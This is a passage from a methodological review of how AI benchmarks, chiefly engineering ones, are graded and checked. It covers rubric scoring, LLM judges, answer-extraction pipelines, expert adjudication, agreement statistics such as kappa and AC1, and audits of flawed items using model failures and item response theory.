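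### Splitting an answer into criteria

A simulation cannot score an explanation of why a machine will fail. *ENGINTERVENE* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) uses rubrics for such questions. The benchmark has 3,229 questions about engineering images, including 240 about a proposed design change. For a diagnosis, the reference answer states where the problem is, what kind of problem it is, which engineering constraint it violates and what may result. For a design change, it also states the purpose of the change, why it works, what must stay the same, which equivalent answers are acceptable and which errors would invalidate an answer.

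The researchers then split each requirement into criteria that a grader can judge separately. If a change must preserve both the clearance around a part and access for maintenance, the rubric has a criterion for each, and the two share the original requirement's points. The researchers fixed the rubrics before testing any model. A language model grades the responses and must support every criterion it marks as met with a word-for-word quotation from the response. This prevents it from giving credit for something the response never mentioned, although the quoted statement may still be wrong.

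An answer can earn most of the available points and still describe an unacceptable design. Claude Opus 4.7 earned 67.8% of the available credit on the design-change questions, but only 30.8% of its answers met every required condition without a critical error. A gap of that size is unsurprising. If an answer had three equally weighted criteria and a model met each of them 68% of the time, independently of the others, it would meet all three only 31% of the time. An engineer who approves a change needs all the conditions to hold at once, so the lower figure is more relevant in practice.

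Rubrics also give credit for repeating the question. Many of the design-change questions state the goal and the conditions to preserve, and a model can earn points by restating them. When Zhang and colleagues retested five models without the images, the average credit on these questions fell only from 50.4% to 47.1%, and one model, Gemma 4-31B, scored almost exactly the same.

A valid solution can be marked wrong because the rubric's author did not foresee it. Bad answers can also score well when a rubric is incomplete. Reviewers examined all 240 design-change items and found that 15 did not sufficiently cover the new problems a change might cause. Until the researchers revised those items, a model could have proposed a harmful change without losing points for the harm.

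### Judges that hold the answer

An LLM judge can handle unexpected wording but may not know the correct answer. Gull and colleagues cite *No Free Labels* (2026) by Krumdick and colleagues, who found that LLM judges agree with experts mainly on questions the judges can answer, unless given a correct reference answer. With a reference, the judge only has to compare two answers.

If the answer key is wrong, a judge that follows instructions to grade against it will mark a correct response wrong. The key also does little to help a judge find faults that leave the final answer unchanged. In a test by Gull and colleagues, four judges flagged at most about a third of the misstated rules that the researchers had planted in otherwise correct solutions.

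Language models can favour responses from their own family, so the choice of judge could also affect scores. Gull and colleagues chose a judge from a company whose models they were not testing. One of its tasks was to look for intermediate results that their matching program could not find. When a judge from another company repeated this task on a sample, no model's score on those results changed by more than 1.9 percentage points. This suggests that the choice between the two judges mattered little, though both could make the same errors.

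### How often scorers are wrong

Xia and colleagues had experts rescore seven models' answers to the same 150 questions from *MechBench*, with 50 multiple-choice, 50 fill-in and 50 open items. Five of the seven averages fell and two rose, with changes between −3.7 and +1.4 points. GPT-5.6 Sol had led with 94.8 and GPT-5.5 had been third with 93.1, but after the review GPT-5.5 led with 92.4 and Sol was second with 91.1.

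These averages probably understate the number of scoring errors, because an undeserved point on one item cancels a missing point on another. Xia and colleagues therefore call the comparison descriptive and say it does not replace an item-by-item analysis of agreement. Surprisingly, the experts gave the three strongest models average scores between 78 and 82 on fill-in items but above 95 on open ones. Open answers may offer more opportunities for partial credit than blanks do.

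Much larger errors can arise earlier, when a program extracts the answer from a model's reply. The best measurements come from cybersecurity, where *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) examined eight benchmarks with ten models. On one multiple-choice set, Gemma-4 scored 45.7% when a program searched its written replies for the letter of an option, and 86.6% when the program instead took the option to which the model assigned the highest probability. Qwen3.6 scored 85.9% with the first method and 59.2% with the second, so the choice of method reverses the ranking of the two models.

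Since those two methods use different outputs from the model, part of the gap may reflect a real difference in how the model behaves. Another comparison applied two scoring rules to the same stored replies from a model called Primus-Merged, which often gave the correct letter and then kept writing. It scored 0.3% when the entire reply had to match the reference and 80.0% when only the beginning had to. On a different benchmark, GPT-5.4 scored 0.3% because the test limited replies to five tokens (short pieces of text), below the service's minimum limit of sixteen. Every request failed, and the scoring program searched the error messages for answer letters. With a limit of sixteen, the model scored 81.4%.

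Accuracy also depends on whether unreadable answers count towards the total. On one task, the scoring program could read only two of Gemma-4's 1,000 answers. Both were correct, and because the benchmark excluded unreadable answers, it reported an accuracy of 100%. Counting all 1,000 answers gives 0.2%. When Berriche and colleagues applied consistent rules to all eight benchmarks, nine of the ten models moved at least three places in the rankings on at least one benchmark.

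Cybersecurity questions differ from engineering calculations, so these figures do not carry over directly. But the same scoring decision affected *EngTrace*, which counts an unreadable answer as wrong. GLM-5.3 returned 99 empty responses out of 2,250 because it reached the output length limit. It ranked seventh of eleven models, but would have ranked first if only readable answers had counted.

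## Checking problems and answers before release

Benchmark builders check problems and reference answers for errors before release. The weakest check is to read the reference solution and look for errors. It is more reliable to have an expert solve the problem before seeing the answer, and better still to have a second expert work independently. When the experts disagree, someone has to decide who is right, which is called adjudication. All of these checks depend on reviewers noticing errors, so a few builders also test the reviewers.

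### Reading the solution or solving the problem

Reading takes little enough effort that reviewers can cover every item. Both stages of the *MechBench* review covered every item, but Xia and colleagues do not claim that the second stage was blind. A reviewer who has seen an answer may simply follow its reasoning.

Showing reviewers competing answers gives them a reason to doubt the reference answer. *SATA-BENCH* (2025), a set of multiple-choice questions with several correct options, gave its annotators the reference answer alongside four anonymous answers from language models. At least two annotators assessed each of 1,650 questions, and a third settled disagreements. When the models make the same mistake as the reference answer, this method can make reviewers less likely to catch it.

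Authors can also catch their own errors by writing out the derivation. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), a collection of mathematics questions from a workshop, required contributors to submit a solution even though the solutions were not used in scoring. In several cases, the contributor found a mistake while writing the solution and corrected the answer.

A reviewer who solves the problem before seeing the reference solution cannot be misled by it. *InsClaimBench* (2026), a benchmark on insurance claims, gave four claims experts the case files and the rules but withheld the reference decisions and amounts. Solving a case takes much longer than reading a solution, and the experts covered only about 10% of the cases.

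GPQA, the science benchmark by Rein and colleagues, used blind solving as a filter. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) summarises the results for its 448 four-option questions. Experts who had a PhD in the field, or were studying for one, answered 65% correctly, or 74% after setting aside clear mistakes they identified in retrospect. Skilled people from outside the field reached 34%, although they spent more than 30 minutes on average and could search the web. The experts' answers are evidence about whether the key is right, whereas the outsiders' answers only help to show that a question is difficult.

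When an expert's answer differs from the key, either could be wrong. GPQA's best-known subset, the 198 "Diamond" questions, avoids this problem by including only questions that both experts answered correctly and most outsiders did not. This filter removes more than half of the original set, including many questions with doubtful keys but also sound questions that were too hard for one of the experts. *MechBench* could keep far more of its questions because its reviewers revised faulty ones, but its answers did not have to pass a comparable blind test.

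### Second opinions and adjudication

A single reviewer's verdict depends heavily on who the reviewer is. For *WirelessMathBench-XL* (2025), five specialists in wireless communications scored candidate problems, and a score of 3 or more counted as a vote to include the problem. Pairs of specialists who scored the same problem disagreed about including it in 882 of 2,456 comparisons (36%). Just under half of these disagreements were between a 2 and a 3, so many were about borderline problems, but in the rest the two scores were further apart.

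Adjudication settles such disputes, but removing the disputed items raises agreement on the rest even if nobody's judgment has improved. *TWIST* (2026), a benchmark about memory in conversations, had two people label 200 items without seeing the intended labels. Adjudicators then discussed 61 items, dropping 39 and keeping 22. Agreement, measured by the kappa statistic, was 0.565 on the full set and 0.851 on the remaining 161 items. The benchmark's builders say that only the lower figure is an unbiased estimate of reliability. They also led the adjudication, so they helped decide which of their own items to keep.

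A review improves the answer key only if someone acts on its findings. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests AI agents on multi-stage analysis, including whether they can decide if an analysis should go ahead. A majority of the experts disagreed with the benchmark's label on 4 of 20 "go" cases and 1 of 40 "no-go" cases. The builders recorded the disagreements but did not change the labels, because they had frozen the scorer before the study. Freezing the scorer stops builders from adjusting the key to suit the results, but it also leaves doubtful labels in place.

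### How EngTrace certifies its templates

*EngTrace* combines all of these checks and documents them unusually well. Its 150 templates are programs that generate problems with their solutions and reject physically invalid combinations of values.

One template is a problem about the mean time until a pumping system fails, and the program first selects one of two layouts. If three pumps are in series, the system stops when any of them fails, so the program adds their failure rates. Rates of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 failures per 1,000 hours add up to 2.0, which gives a mean time of 500 hours. If two identical pumps run in parallel, the system stops only when both have failed. If each pump has a mean life of 2,000 hours, the first failure comes after 1,000 hours on average and the surviving pump lasts another 2,000, so the system's mean time to failure is 3,000 hours.

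The evaluation set has 15 problems from each template, so a mistake in one program can spoil all 15. Gull and colleagues therefore certify the program itself in three stages.

The researchers ran each of the 150 templates with 500 random seeds, the starting values that determine which numbers a program draws, producing 75,000 problems. Software confirmed that each template ran without errors, gave the same output when repeated and kept to the required format. It also recalculated the printed steps from their printed inputs, and the researchers checked by hand the few kinds of line it could not read. All the templates passed. But these tests only show that the arithmetic follows from the formula, so a template that used the wrong exponent in Manning's formula throughout would still pass.

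Three LLM judges scored each template's code and three sample problems for physical plausibility, mathematical correctness and clarity. They raised doubts about 24 templates. Gull and colleagues checked the 45 claims in the judges' explanations and found that 34 were valid. After revisions, the judges passed 147 templates and gave the other three mixed scores.

The experts then rejected 15 templates by majority. All 15 were among the 147 that the screen had passed, so about one in ten of its passes was wrong, though it was useful for finding things to fix. The experts rejected none of the three templates that still divided the judges. On a five-point scale, the judges' scores differed from the experts' by an average of only 0.19 points for mathematical correctness, but by 0.59 for plausibility and 0.79 for clarity.

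Three experts in each of the five branches reviewed that branch's 30 templates, mixed with four more that contained planted errors. The experts knew about the planted errors but not where they were. They did not see the judges' scores or discuss a template until all three had submitted a verdict. For each template, the expert first solved one problem by hand, and the review software revealed the solution only after the expert had entered an answer. If the two answers differed by more than 1%, the expert had to find out which was right. The expert could then read the code and four more problems before approving the template or rejecting it with a written reason.

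In the first round, 459 of the 504 hand calculations with a comparable number (91%) matched the reference answer within 1%. The match rate for the real templates may be well above that, because the 504 include templates with planted errors, where a careful expert should usually disagree with the reference. Three of the four planted errors in each branch changed the final answer. With three experts in each of five branches, these errors could account for as many as 44 of the 45 mismatches. The other mismatch cannot come from a planted error, because the expert who made that calculation went on to approve the template.

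Experts still needed to read the solution after doing the hand calculation. They issued 103 rejections in the first round, 60 for planted errors and 43 for real templates, and only 44 followed a mismatch with the hand calculation. A template can produce the right number and still have an implausible scenario, an ambiguous question or a false intermediate step. The experts also had to read the solution paths they had not worked through. In 92 of the 150 templates, the published problems follow at least two solution paths, as with the pumps, where a calculation for pumps in series does not test the parallel case.

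### Testing the reviewers

The 20 planted errors show how well the reviewers noticed mistakes. Gull and colleagues used the same four types of error in every branch. The first was a wrong constant, such as an electrical permittivity ten times too large. The second was a faulty unit conversion, such as multiplying kilopascals by 100 to get pascals. The third was a reversed sign, as in a soil problem where water pressure was added to the total stress instead of subtracted. The fourth was a single wrong printed result, such as a support force on a beam 4% too high.

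Every expert rejected all four planted errors in their branch, 60 out of 60 in total. If experts missed 5% of such errors, they would catch all 60 only about one time in twenty, so the true miss rate for errors of this kind is probably below 5%. That estimate is somewhat generous, because the 60 readings involve only 20 different errors, and people who know that errors have been planted may look harder than usual.

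All 20 errors also involve a wrong number. Gull and colleagues did not use them to test whether experts notice when a question lacks information, which the later rounds suggest is harder. The experts rejected 22 templates at least once in the first round. Each of these, and any template whose code changed later, went back to the same three experts until all three approved it.

| Round | Templates reviewed | Rejections | Hand calculations that matched |
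|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150, plus 20 with planted errors | 43 of 450 (excluding planted) | 459 of 504 (including planted) |
| 2 | 22 | 10 of 66 | 66 of 66 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

In round 2, every hand calculation matched, but the experts still rejected five templates. By the end of round 3, they had unanimously approved all 150. Round 4 was needed only because the researchers had widened the range of values in two templates. Round 5 dealt with the two questions, described earlier, that needed a fuller problem statement. The experts had apparently approved these incomplete questions unanimously in earlier rounds.

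Final unanimity is weak evidence of how much the experts agreed, because the process continued until they did. Agreement in the first round is a better measure.

### Why two measures of agreement differ

For that round, Gull and colleagues report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.589 and a Gwet's AC1 of 0.914. These agreement statistics differ even though both use the same 450 decisions on the real templates. The published totals are enough to reconstruct how the votes were split. Three experts form three pairs, and a pair agrees when both approve or both reject.

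| Experts who rejected | Templates | Agreeing pairs per template | Agreeing pairs in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 128 | 3 | 384 |
| One | 7 | 1 | 7 |
| Two | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| Three | 6 | 3 | 18 |
| All templates | 150 | | 418 of 450 |

The observed agreement is 418/450, or 0.929. Some of it could be luck, so both statistics subtract the agreement expected by chance:

statistic = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

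A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The two statistics differ only in how they estimate chance agreement.

Fleiss' kappa imagines experts who vote at random but approve as often as the real ones did. The real experts approved 407 of 450 times (0.904) and rejected 43 times (0.096). Two random voters would both approve with probability 0.904² and both reject with probability 0.096², so

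chance = 0.904² + 0.096² = 0.827

kappa = (0.929 − 0.827) / (1 − 0.827) = 0.589

Random voters who approve nearly everything would agree 83% of the time, which leaves real experts little room to do better. Gwet's AC1 assumes that people guess only on cases they find hard, and it treats a lopsided split of votes as a sign that few cases were hard. For two categories,

chance = 2 × 0.904 × 0.096 = 0.173

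AC1 = (0.929 − 0.173) / (1 − 0.173) = 0.914

High agreement with low kappa is a common combination, known as the kappa paradox. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, recommend AC1 for such data. The effect disappears when verdicts are more evenly split. In *InsClaimBench*, one pair of experts agreed on 91.5% of judgments, slightly less than the *EngTrace* experts, but had a kappa of 0.822. One of the experts in the study answered "true" 59% of the time and "false" 41%, so chance explains much less of the agreement.

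Kappa can be lower for the group that agrees more often. In *EngTrace*, the electrical engineers were unanimous on 90% of their templates and the mechanical engineers on 80%. Yet kappa is only 0.365 for the electrical engineers, compared with 0.627 for the mechanical engineers, because the electrical engineers rejected so little. AC1 is higher for the electrical engineers, as expected, at 0.926 compared with 0.792. In civil and industrial engineering, where the experts approved everything, kappa is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero.

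Gull and colleagues call their kappa "deflated" for this reason, but it is still informative. When one expert approved a template, a given colleague agreed 96% of the time, but when one expert rejected a template, a given colleague agreed only 63% of the time. The lower agreement on bad templates matters because the review exists to find them, and the AC1 of 0.914 does not show it. One expert picked at random from each panel would have caught, on average, 12 of the 15 templates that a majority rejected, which is a good argument for paying for more than one reviewer.

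The usual verbal labels for agreement don't help. On a widely used scale for kappa, 0.589 is "moderate" and anything above 0.81 is "almost perfect". *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that the scale's inventors admitted its cut-offs were arbitrary. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* adds that the scale is not appropriate for AC1.

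### What a sample can prove

Full review by three experts is expensive, so many builders check a sample and estimate the error rate for the rest. Zhang and colleagues sampled 500 of the 3,229 questions in *ENGINTERVENE*. Seven reviewers with suitable engineering backgrounds assessed questions they had not written, and judged 490 of the 500 reference answers correct (98.0%, with a 95% confidence interval from 96.4% to 98.9%).

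The interval accounts for chance in which questions were sampled. A different sample of 500 might have contained six wrong answers or fifteen. Across the whole benchmark, the interval corresponds to roughly 35 to 116 wrong reference answers, with a central estimate of 65. Its width depends mainly on the number of questions checked. If 98 answers in a sample of 100 had been correct, the same method would give a wider interval of 93.0% to 99.4%.

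However, Zhang and colleagues took 300 of the sample's 500 questions from the open-ended tasks, which make up only a third of the benchmark. A benchmark-wide error estimate should therefore weight the open-ended and multiple-choice parts by their true sizes. With that weighting, the error rate would be about 1.1% if all ten wrong answers were in the open-ended part and about 3.3% if all ten were in the multiple-choice part.

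An item can also be faulty even when its reference answer is correct. Only 474 of the 500 questions passed every check that applied to them, including checks for clear wording and a complete rubric. In the separate review of the 240 design-change questions, 22 failed at least one criterion. Zhang and colleagues corrected the faults they found, but sampling could not show them which of the remaining questions were faulty. At a rate of 2%, about 55 of the 2,729 unsampled questions would have a wrong reference answer.

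The calculation also assumes that the reviewers recognise wrong answers. If they missed half of the wrong answers, the true error rate would be 4%, which lies outside the reported interval. A team could measure the share of errors its reviewers catch by planting known errors in the sample. If the reviewers caught 80% of the planted errors and found ten real ones, the team could estimate that the sample contained about 12 or 13 real errors.

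### When reviewers share the author's mistake

Blind solving prevents a reviewer from following a faulty solution, but it does not help if the reviewer learned the same mistake as the author. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) found many answer keys that treat depreciation and percentage growth as linear when they are exponential. Suppose a machine costs $10,000 and loses 10% of its value each year. After three years it is worth $7,290, but an author who subtracts $1,000 a year gets $7,000. A reviewer who makes the same mistake would also get $7,000 without seeing the key.

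A small amount of shared error can undo much of the benefit of a strict filter. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 multiple-choice questions, 100 have a wrong key, and the filter keeps only questions where two blind experts both choose the keyed answer. If each expert independently answers 74% of the sound questions correctly, about 493 of those 900 survive. If each independently picks the wrong keyed option on 10% of the flawed questions, only one of those 100 survives, or 0.2% of the filtered set. But if both experts share the question writer's misconception on 30 of the flawed questions, about 31 flawed questions survive and make up 6% of the set.

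Agreement statistics cannot detect a mistake that experts share, since it counts as agreement. *DMAIC-Bench* makes the same point about its own experts and says that other evidence is needed to show that a shared judgment is correct. In engineering, that evidence could be a simulation, a measurement or a derivation by a different method. Planted errors don't help either, because benchmark builders can only plant mistakes they recognise as mistakes.

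Answers from the models being tested can also help reviewers find faulty questions. For *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, an expert used statistical signals from models' answers to choose which questions to examine, and found 16 invalid ones that an earlier revision had missed.

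## Reviewing the items that models fail

After models have answered a benchmark, reviewers can look for errors in it by checking the items that were marked wrong. Flawed items are concentrated among these, much as they are when benchmark builders keep only the questions that models fail.

### Why flawed items collect among the failures

Suppose a share ρ of a benchmark's items is flawed. A model answers a sound item correctly with probability a, and matches the reference answer of a flawed item with probability m. The flawed items it fails then make up ρ(1 − m) of the benchmark, and the sound items it fails make up (1 − ρ)(1 − a). The chance that a failed item is flawed is the first quantity divided by the sum of the two:

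P(flawed, given failed) = ρ(1 − m) / [ρ(1 − m) + (1 − ρ)(1 − a)]

When m = 0, this formula reduces to the earlier one for screening questions with models. The table applies the full formula to 1,000 items with ρ = m = 0.05.

| Accuracy on sound items (a) | Flawed items failed | Sound items failed | Chance that a failed item is flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 47.5 | 475 | 9% |
| 0.80 | 47.5 | 190 | 20% |
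| 0.90 | 47.5 | 95 | 33% |
| 0.95 | 47.5 | 47.5 | 50% |
| 0.99 | 47.5 | 9.5 | 83% |

A reviewer who checks every item a model fails finds the same flawed items in each row, but has to read more than 520 items for the weakest model and only 95 for a strong model with a = 0.95.

The result also depends on m, which is hard to know in advance. If the model matches half of the flawed references, the chance at a = 0.95 falls from 50% to 34%, and 25 of the 50 flawed items pass, so nobody reviews them. A high m is plausible when the model shares the author's misconception, or when the problem omits an assumption and the model guesses the author's.

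Audits of the items that models fail have found higher shares of faulty items than most of those in the table. *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes OpenAI's review of a set of software tasks that the company had already curated to remove impossible ones. OpenAI audited the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of those, or at least 16% of the whole set, had tests that reject working solutions.

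In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), Ansari, Sun and colleagues had physicists review 250 questions, from four benchmarks, that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt. The physicists attributed 143 of the failures to the question or its reference answer, 95 to the scorer and only 12 to the model. In one scoring error, the model gave the tension in a rope as P/(3√6), where P is the weight of a ball. The reference answer was √6·P/18, which is equal, but the scorer compared the form of the expressions and gave no credit. The formula above omits such scoring errors, so it can overstate how many failures are due to the model.

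### The BioEVAL audit

These audits don't show how many of the questions that models answer correctly are flawed. In *BioEVAL*, Ye, Chandran Suja and colleagues (2026) included some correctly answered questions in their review. Their bioengineering benchmark had 380 multiple-choice questions from research groups in North America, Europe and Asia. The head of each group had reviewed its questions before release, and a central team had checked them again.

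After 21 models answered the questions, the researchers took the 20 hardest, which at most three models answered correctly, and 20 that every model answered correctly. They shuffled the 40 and sent them to experts in the participating groups without revealing which questions the models had failed. A reviewer who knows that models failed a question may search harder for a fault in it.

Experts from 17 groups cast 231 votes, with a median of five per question. They voted only on questions within their expertise, choosing to retain, revise or remove each one. If at least three experts voted and two thirds of them agreed on whether the question needed a change, their decision stood. Questions that split the panel went back for revision, and questions with fewer than three votes and no objections were kept.

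| Questions | Retain | Revise | Remove | Votes to retain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 hardest | 4 | 14 | 2 | 36% of 109 |
| 20 easiest | 15 | 5 | 0 | 78% of 122 |

The panels asked for changes to 16 of the 20 hardest questions and 5 of the 20 easiest (p = 0.0012). The reviewers blamed many of the failures shared by nearly all models on ambiguous phrasing, unclear superlatives such as "least important", or a second defensible answer, rather than on the depth of knowledge required.

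Several of the hardest questions came from bioimaging and computation, so without the audit, their low scores could have been mistaken for a weakness of the models in those fields. But four of the hardest questions passed review unchanged, so near-universal failure is a good reason to examine an item but doesn't prove that it is flawed.

Ye and colleagues withheld all 21 questions and recalculated every score from the stored answers to the other 359. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then scored 90%. If it had failed all 16 of the withheld hard questions, its score on the original 380 would have been 86.3%, so withholding the questions raised its score by at most 3.7 points.

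The other 340 questions received no such audit. A review of 20 questions that every model had answered correctly suggests that some of the 340 need work too, since 5 of the 20 needed a change (25%, with a 95% confidence interval of 11% to 47%). The researchers took the first 20 of the 31 such questions by question number, rather than a random sample. The numbering followed the alphabetical list of laboratories, so a few laboratories may dominate the sample. The reviewers all belonged to the consortium that wrote the benchmark, and may have known who had written a question.

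"Revise" can also cover problems other than a wrong answer. An easy question with clumsy wording may still have the right answer in the key, in which case the models that got it right were scored correctly.

### Why reviewing only failures raises scores

Most teams can't review every item, so they review only the ones the model failed. This biases the corrected score upwards, because the model gains marks when reviewers find that the reference answer was wrong, but keeps any marks it got by matching a wrong reference answer.

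Suppose 50 of 1,000 items have a wrong reference answer, and a model answers 855 of the other 950 correctly. On the 50 flawed items, it matches the wrong reference 10 times, gives the true answer 35 times and makes some other mistake 5 times. Its published score is 855 + 10 = 865, or 86.5%. If reviewers corrected all 50 references, it would score 855 + 35 = 890, or 89.0%. If they corrected only the items it failed, it would keep credit for the 10 wrong answers that matched the reference and score 900, or 90.0%. One percentage point of that 3.5-point gain would come from wrong answers still marked correct.

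Ansari and colleagues' work on CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 questions on the theory of solids and liquids, suggests how many flawed items such a review can miss. Their physicists reviewed every question, regardless of how the model had answered, and repaired 29 and excluded one. GPT-5.6-Sol had failed only 14 of the 50 on all four of its attempts, so the rule used for the other four benchmarks would have missed at least 16 of the 30 flawed questions.

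The model also earned at least a third of its credit on those flawed questions, since its average score before the review was 61%, or 30.5 questions, and only 20 questions were sound. Some of that credit may have been deserved, because a repair could consist of stating an assumption the author had left out. For example, a question from another set, CritPt, asked for the energy of a magnetic system without specifying which of two standard conventions to use, and the two give energies that differ by a factor of four. A model that happens to use the author's convention can match the reference answer.

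Reviewing one model's failures can also favour that model over others. On UGPhysics, a set of undergraduate physics problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro led GPT-5.6-Sol by 86.5% to 83.0% before the review. Reviewers then excluded flawed questions found among GPT-5.6-Sol's failures, and GPT-5.6-Sol led by 92.1% to 90.9%. Flawed questions that only Gemini had failed would have stayed in the set, so reviewing the failures of every model compared would have been fairer. The new scores also used a different scorer, so the choice of failures to review may explain only part of the reversal.

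The simplest remedy is to review a random control sample of passed items. In the example with 1,000 items, the model passed 865, of which 10 had a wrong reference. A team that checks 100 of the 865 should find about one of these, though it has a 29% chance of finding none. Even a sample with no wrong references is useful. It would be unlikely if more than about 3% of the passes were flawed, so the team can put an upper limit on the undeserved credit.

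The team should shuffle the control items, which the models passed, in with the failed items, as in the BioEVAL audit. Reviewers then can't tell which items the models failed, and their verdicts on the controls show how often they object to an ordinary question. If they find a wrong reference answer among the controls, the team has to remove the credit that models received for matching it.

### Choosing which items to open first

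Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, used the most inclusive version of this approach. They revised samples from fifteen older benchmarks, aiming to create "platinum" benchmarks in which every remaining failure is the model's fault. They gave each question to several leading models and inspected by hand every question that at least one of them missed. They replaced the reference answer if it was the only problem, and removed questions that were contradictory, ambiguous or missing necessary information.

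Reviewers removed 27 of the 300 questions in SVAMP, a set of school arithmetic problems, and corrected 3 answers. The average number of errors per model fell from 18.8 to 4.3, so 77% of the original errors came from faults in the benchmark. The share was 5% for high-school mathematics questions from MMLU, where most errors were the models' own.

Vendrow and colleagues call their counts a lower bound because they did not review questions on which every model agreed with the reference answer. Their caution was justified, since *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* later reported the 16 extra invalid questions described earlier in GSM8K, one of the fifteen sets that Vendrow and colleagues revised. The later study also counted scoring problems, which the platinum revision did not cover.

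On a harder benchmark, reviewing every item that at least one model missed can mean reviewing most of the benchmark, so reviewers need a narrower rule. They can start with the items that every model missed. *From Small to Large* (2026) lists 107 medical questions that all twelve of its models missed. One refers to a figure missing from the dataset. In another, two of the answer options are cut off, and every model chose to assess the patient and call for help, while the keyed answer was to check the pulse. No independent clinician judged the 107 questions, so the number with real errors is unknown.

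A similar check on statistics exams produced mostly false alarms. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) took the questions that at most one model had answered correctly and checked them against the original exam papers. Two had wrong answers in the key. The rest were hard, depended on an image or referred to another question.

Item–total correlation measures whether the models that pass an item also score well on the whole benchmark. The key for the earlier depreciation problem wrongly subtracts the same amount every year. Suppose five models have total scores of 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90. The two weakest make the same mistake and pass, while the three strongest answer correctly and fail. The correlation between passing the item and total score is −0.87. Correcting the key would reverse the marks and change the correlation to +0.87.

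*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* proves that these correlations must be positive if a single ability determines every answer. The paper flags items using a related statistic, an item's average correlation with the others. Experts reviewed the 50 most suspicious items in each of nine benchmarks, and in the benchmark where the method worked best, they confirmed that 84% of those items were flawed.

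The assumption that a benchmark measures a single ability is weak for engineering benchmarks. Models that are excellent at circuits could be poor at soil mechanics, so if a benchmark consists mostly of circuit problems, a sound soil problem could correlate negatively with the total score. Calculating the correlation within each branch would reduce this effect but leave fewer items for each calculation. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) warns more generally that many item statistics work efficiently only when their assumptions hold.

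The number and variety of models also matter. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* recommends 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations, far more than most engineering benchmarks have tested. With little data, the statistics may reveal almost nothing. In *BenchBench* (2026), a study of automatically generated items, two people checked 146 items and found fatal flaws in five. Generators with more negatively correlated items tended to have more fatal flaws, but the confidence interval ran from −0.60 to 1.00, so there may be no relationship.

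### Item response theory

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used a more detailed model of how answers depend on ability. Item response theory comes from educational testing. It estimates an ability θ for each test taker and fits a curve to each item:

P(match) = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−k(θ − b)))

Here P(match) is the chance that a model of ability θ gives the reference answer. The difficulty b sets where the curve changes, and k sets how steeply. The floor c allows for guessing by weak models, and the ceiling d is the chance that an arbitrarily strong model gives the reference answer. d should be close to 1 for a sound item, even a very hard one, and close to 0 for an item whose reference is wrong, because the strongest models will rarely give that answer.

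Land and Bikel fit each item's curve twice, once with the ceiling fixed at 1 and once at 0, and compare how well the two curves match the actual answers. If the curve with the ceiling at 0 fits better, stronger models are less likely to agree with the key, and the item goes to review. The depreciation item would show this pattern.

Applied to 114 models and 20,986 items from seven benchmarks, the method flagged 874 items. Of these, 81% were mislabelled or subjective (more than one answer was acceptable), compared with 3% of unflagged items. Leaving subjective items aside, 95% of the 200 most suspicious items were mislabelled. Simpler rankings did almost as well. Ranking items by how many of the ten strongest models disagreed with the key gave 91.5%, and ranking them by low correlation with the rest of the test gave 88%.

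The method fitted curves to 19,164 items and did not flag roughly 18,300 of them. About 3% of these unflagged items, or 550, were mislabelled or subjective, compared with about 710 of the flagged items. A team that reviewed every flagged item would still miss more than 40% of the problem items.

These percentages also depend on the judgment of GPT-5.4. Nobody could check 20,000 items by hand, so GPT-5.4 read arguments from models on both sides and decided which items were mislabelled. Removing it from the 114 models hardly changed the ranking, but strong models tend to make the same mistakes, which could still make the method look better than it is.

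Most of the evidence comes from material unlike engineering problems. Of the 874 flagged items, 842 belong to sets that ask which of several chatbot responses is better. The other 32 come from mathematics and science questions with a factual answer, and six of those are from GPQA's Diamond set. Land and Bikel counted the six as false alarms because they assumed that GPQA's expert-checked key was correct. They attribute such flags to weak models guessing at random while strong models settle on the same plausible wrong option. Because the models' answers alone don't show whether this has happened or the key is wrong, Land and Bikel describe a flag as "a review queue and not a relabeling".

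The method also needs many models. With all 114, 98% of the 100 most suspicious items were mislabelled. The figure fell to 90% with 29 models and 71% with seven, which was slightly worse than counting disagreements. With the eleven models tested on *EngTrace*, it would fall between 71% and 90%. Items that every model fails need separate treatment because they don't distinguish strong models from weak ones. Land and Bikel found 27 of these and inspected them by hand.

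### Sorting the queue with a language model

A team without dozens of models can use one model to check the answer key directly. Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026), in *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, tried this on two datasets that test translation from English into formal logic. Two reviewers with mathematical training first judged whether each original formula was correct. Each checked half of the items, then the other's half. They disagreed on 9.1% of the FOLIO items and 7% of the MALLS items, and settled these cases by discussion.

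The review found wrong formulas in 117 of 275 FOLIO items (42.5%) and 42 of 100 MALLS items. The FOLIO figure is high partly because 73 of its items are whole stories of about six sentences, and one wrong sentence makes the whole story count as wrong. With corrected references, the accuracy of three language models rose by 11 to 23 percentage points. The strongest of the three, Gemma 4 31B, gained the most on both sets, which would be expected if a better model gives more correct answers that are marked wrong under an incorrect key.

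The researchers then measured how much of this work a model could have saved. They gave it each sentence, the existing formula and the meaning of every symbol, and asked it to label the formula correct, incorrect or uncertain. The model also proposed a replacement for any formula it labeled incorrect or uncertain. Reviewers would first check the items with unreadable outputs or uncertain labels, then those labeled incorrect, and finally those labeled correct.

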